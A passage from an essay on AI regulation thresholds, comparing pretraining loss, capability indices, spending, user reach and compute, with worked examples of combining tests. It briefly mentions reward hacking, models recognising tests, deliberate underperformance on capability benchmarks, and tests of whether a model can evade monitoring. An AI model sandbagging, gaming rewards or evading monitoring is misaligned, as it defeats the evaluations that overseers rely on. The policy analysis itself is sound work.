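OpenAI acknowledged that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on December 4, argued that this makes loss unsuitable as the only limit, and cited OpenAI's models as evidence. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
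|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's public index also puts o3 well above GPT-4.5, so the argument doesn't rest on Anthropic's private tests. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability but a high loss doesn't rule out greater ability.

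Kaplan also worries that companies might respond to a cap on pretraining by relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores or goals its developers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell as pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that this comparison is uncertain because models increasingly recognise tests.

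A company could also manipulate the loss directly. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and no limit would apply to it. An auditor would spot this trick, but might struggle to tell whether a change in tokens or in the training objective was honest research. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods under the limit. If a company later broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities could jump.

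They still support the limit, because slowing one source of progress is useful even if others continue, and developers could extend the agreement later. That is a reasonable argument for using loss to slow progress, but a weaker one for using it as a legal threshold, because the same gap exempts o3 from duties that apply to GPT-4.5.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside each company would check the results. This combination covers more of what matters, but a regulator would have to set three thresholds instead of one.

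### The size of the developer

A law can avoid ranking models by covering developers instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), proposes regulating the largest frontier developers and suggests spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. The FRONTIER Act bill would similarly place heavier duties on developers above certain levels of revenue and spending.

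Spending is a useful measure because it includes experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, however a company divides them among training runs, as well as work on models the company never sells. Companies budget for it in advance, and financial auditors already know how to examine it. A company could try to hide some of it by recording it as ordinary computing costs or by moving research to a subsidiary, but moving research is less effective if the law counts affiliates together, as California's revenue test does.

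A spending test could miss a small developer that trains a dangerous model. If 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, a training run of 1.8 × 10^24 costs about $2.5 million. Even if failed attempts and staff multiplied that by 20, the total would be $50 million, a twentieth of the bill's lower spending test of $1 billion. A developer that learned from a larger company's published model might make considerable progress on that budget. A spending test can also cover the wrong companies, such as one that invests $1 billion in recommending videos.

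The objection is more serious for some duties than for others. Company-wide safety plans and protections for staff who report problems make most sense at large organisations. But testing whether a model can help make weapons makes sense wherever someone trains such a model, so the developer's size is a poor proxy for who should have that duty.

### The number of users

Some harms depend less on what a model can do than on how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation. One conversation would have little effect, but millions could shift public opinion, even if the model is far from the frontier. Röttger and colleagues expect such harms to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but think they are almost certainly happening already.

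One proposed measure is reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model. Each company that offers a model would report how many registered users sent it more than a certain number of requests in a given month. Where no registration is needed, the company would count internet addresses instead. It would also report the customers who connect their own software to the model. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all the companies offering it.

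Both the companies that supply models and the companies that build apps on them have to report how many users they have. If a start-up builds an app on another company's model and two million people use the app, the supplier sees only one customer, so the start-up has to report the two million. Röttger and colleagues reject public substitutes such as downloads and search traffic because these measure popularity more than use. They also reject surveys because few people know which version of a model they are using. They prefer user counts to revenue or staff numbers for deciding who must report, since a small company may serve many people.

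Counting users separately for each version of a model creates a loophole. A company with 12 million users could spread them over four slightly different versions and stay under a threshold of five million for each. The regulator would need a rule for treating closely related versions as one model.

Reach is only known after release and can change every month, so it can't trigger safety tests before a launch. The duties in the draft code of practice for systemic-risk models also fit reach poorly, because Röttger and colleagues found that the draft concentrated on dangerous capabilities. Protecting a model from theft, for example, does nothing about political bias, although the code's general duties to assess and report risks could cover that bias. Reach therefore makes more sense as a separate reason to regulate a model, with its own duties, than as a substitute for compute.

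### Compute as a first filter

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Who can check it | A way to manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | An auditor with the training records, partly the supplier of the chips | Stop just short of the line |
| Capability score | After training | Anyone with access to the model and the tests | Perform badly on purpose |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly before training, exactly after pretraining | An auditor with the base model and a shared test set | Spoil predictions without losing ability |
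| Developer's spending | Roughly from the budget, exactly from the yearly accounts | Financial auditors | Move costs to another company |
| Number of users | After release | The companies that host the model | Split users among versions |

Heim and Koessler base their case for using compute as a first filter largely on the criteria in the table's middle columns. The calculation also takes little work, and a company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used and for how long. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law and AI paper that Heim co-wrote, makes the same recommendation.

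Compute is "externally checkable" by an official with access to records, but not by the public. Outsiders' estimates of Claude's compute turned out to be far too high. The filter also has to let through the models that matter, so its threshold must be lower if compute becomes a rougher predictor of capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that regulators can track compute and roughly predict capabilities from it, but that companies are turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning when a model is used, as pretraining yields smaller gains.

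### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

A law that combines tests has to state whether a model must meet all of them or any one of them. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. A compute test covers 20 models, seven of them dangerous, and a capability test covers 15, eight of them dangerous. Nine models, six of them dangerous, meet both tests, so a law that requires both would cover only those nine. A law that requires either one would cover 26 models, nine of them dangerous.

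| | Compute only | Capability only | Compute and capability | Compute or capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 20 | 15 | 9 | 26 |
| Wrong inclusions | 13 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| Misses | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Models that need the capability test | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Joining the tests with "and" never adds a wrong inclusion, but it keeps every miss that either test makes. Joining them with "or" does the reverse. In this example, moving from "and" to "or" adds 14 wrong inclusions and prevents three misses. The change is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a wrong inclusion.

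Existing laws combine compute with other criteria either as alternatives or as joint requirements. Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers a model that meets "any" of its conditions, so the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. California's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue, so a developer below either threshold avoids them. Raising the compute threshold does more harm under California's kind of rule, because no other test can cover a model that falls below it.

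The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easy a law is to evade. Under "and", a developer can avoid the law by staying below any one threshold. For example, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a low-cost sequence of tests that exempts a model from all further testing if it scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, so a company could escape by doing badly on that benchmark alone. Under "or", a company would have to stay below every threshold at once, which is much harder if it also wants to sell a good model.

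A compute filter followed by a capability test is an "and" rule, and in the example it misses two dangerous models that the capability test alone would have caught. If lowering the compute threshold sends 20 more models to the capability test, including those two, the combined rule covers eight dangerous models instead of six, and wrong inclusions rise from three to at most seven. Hobbhahn and colleagues would avoid any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. With six benchmarks within those limits, testing the 20 additional models would take up to $120,000 in computing and 360 days of work. Specialised tests for weapons or cyberattacks would cost more.

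The argument for a high compute threshold is much weaker when crossing it triggers only a test, because most harmless models can be exempted from further duties after a few days. Security and notification duties must apply before the test result is known, so a law might base those duties on compute and the more expensive ones on the result.
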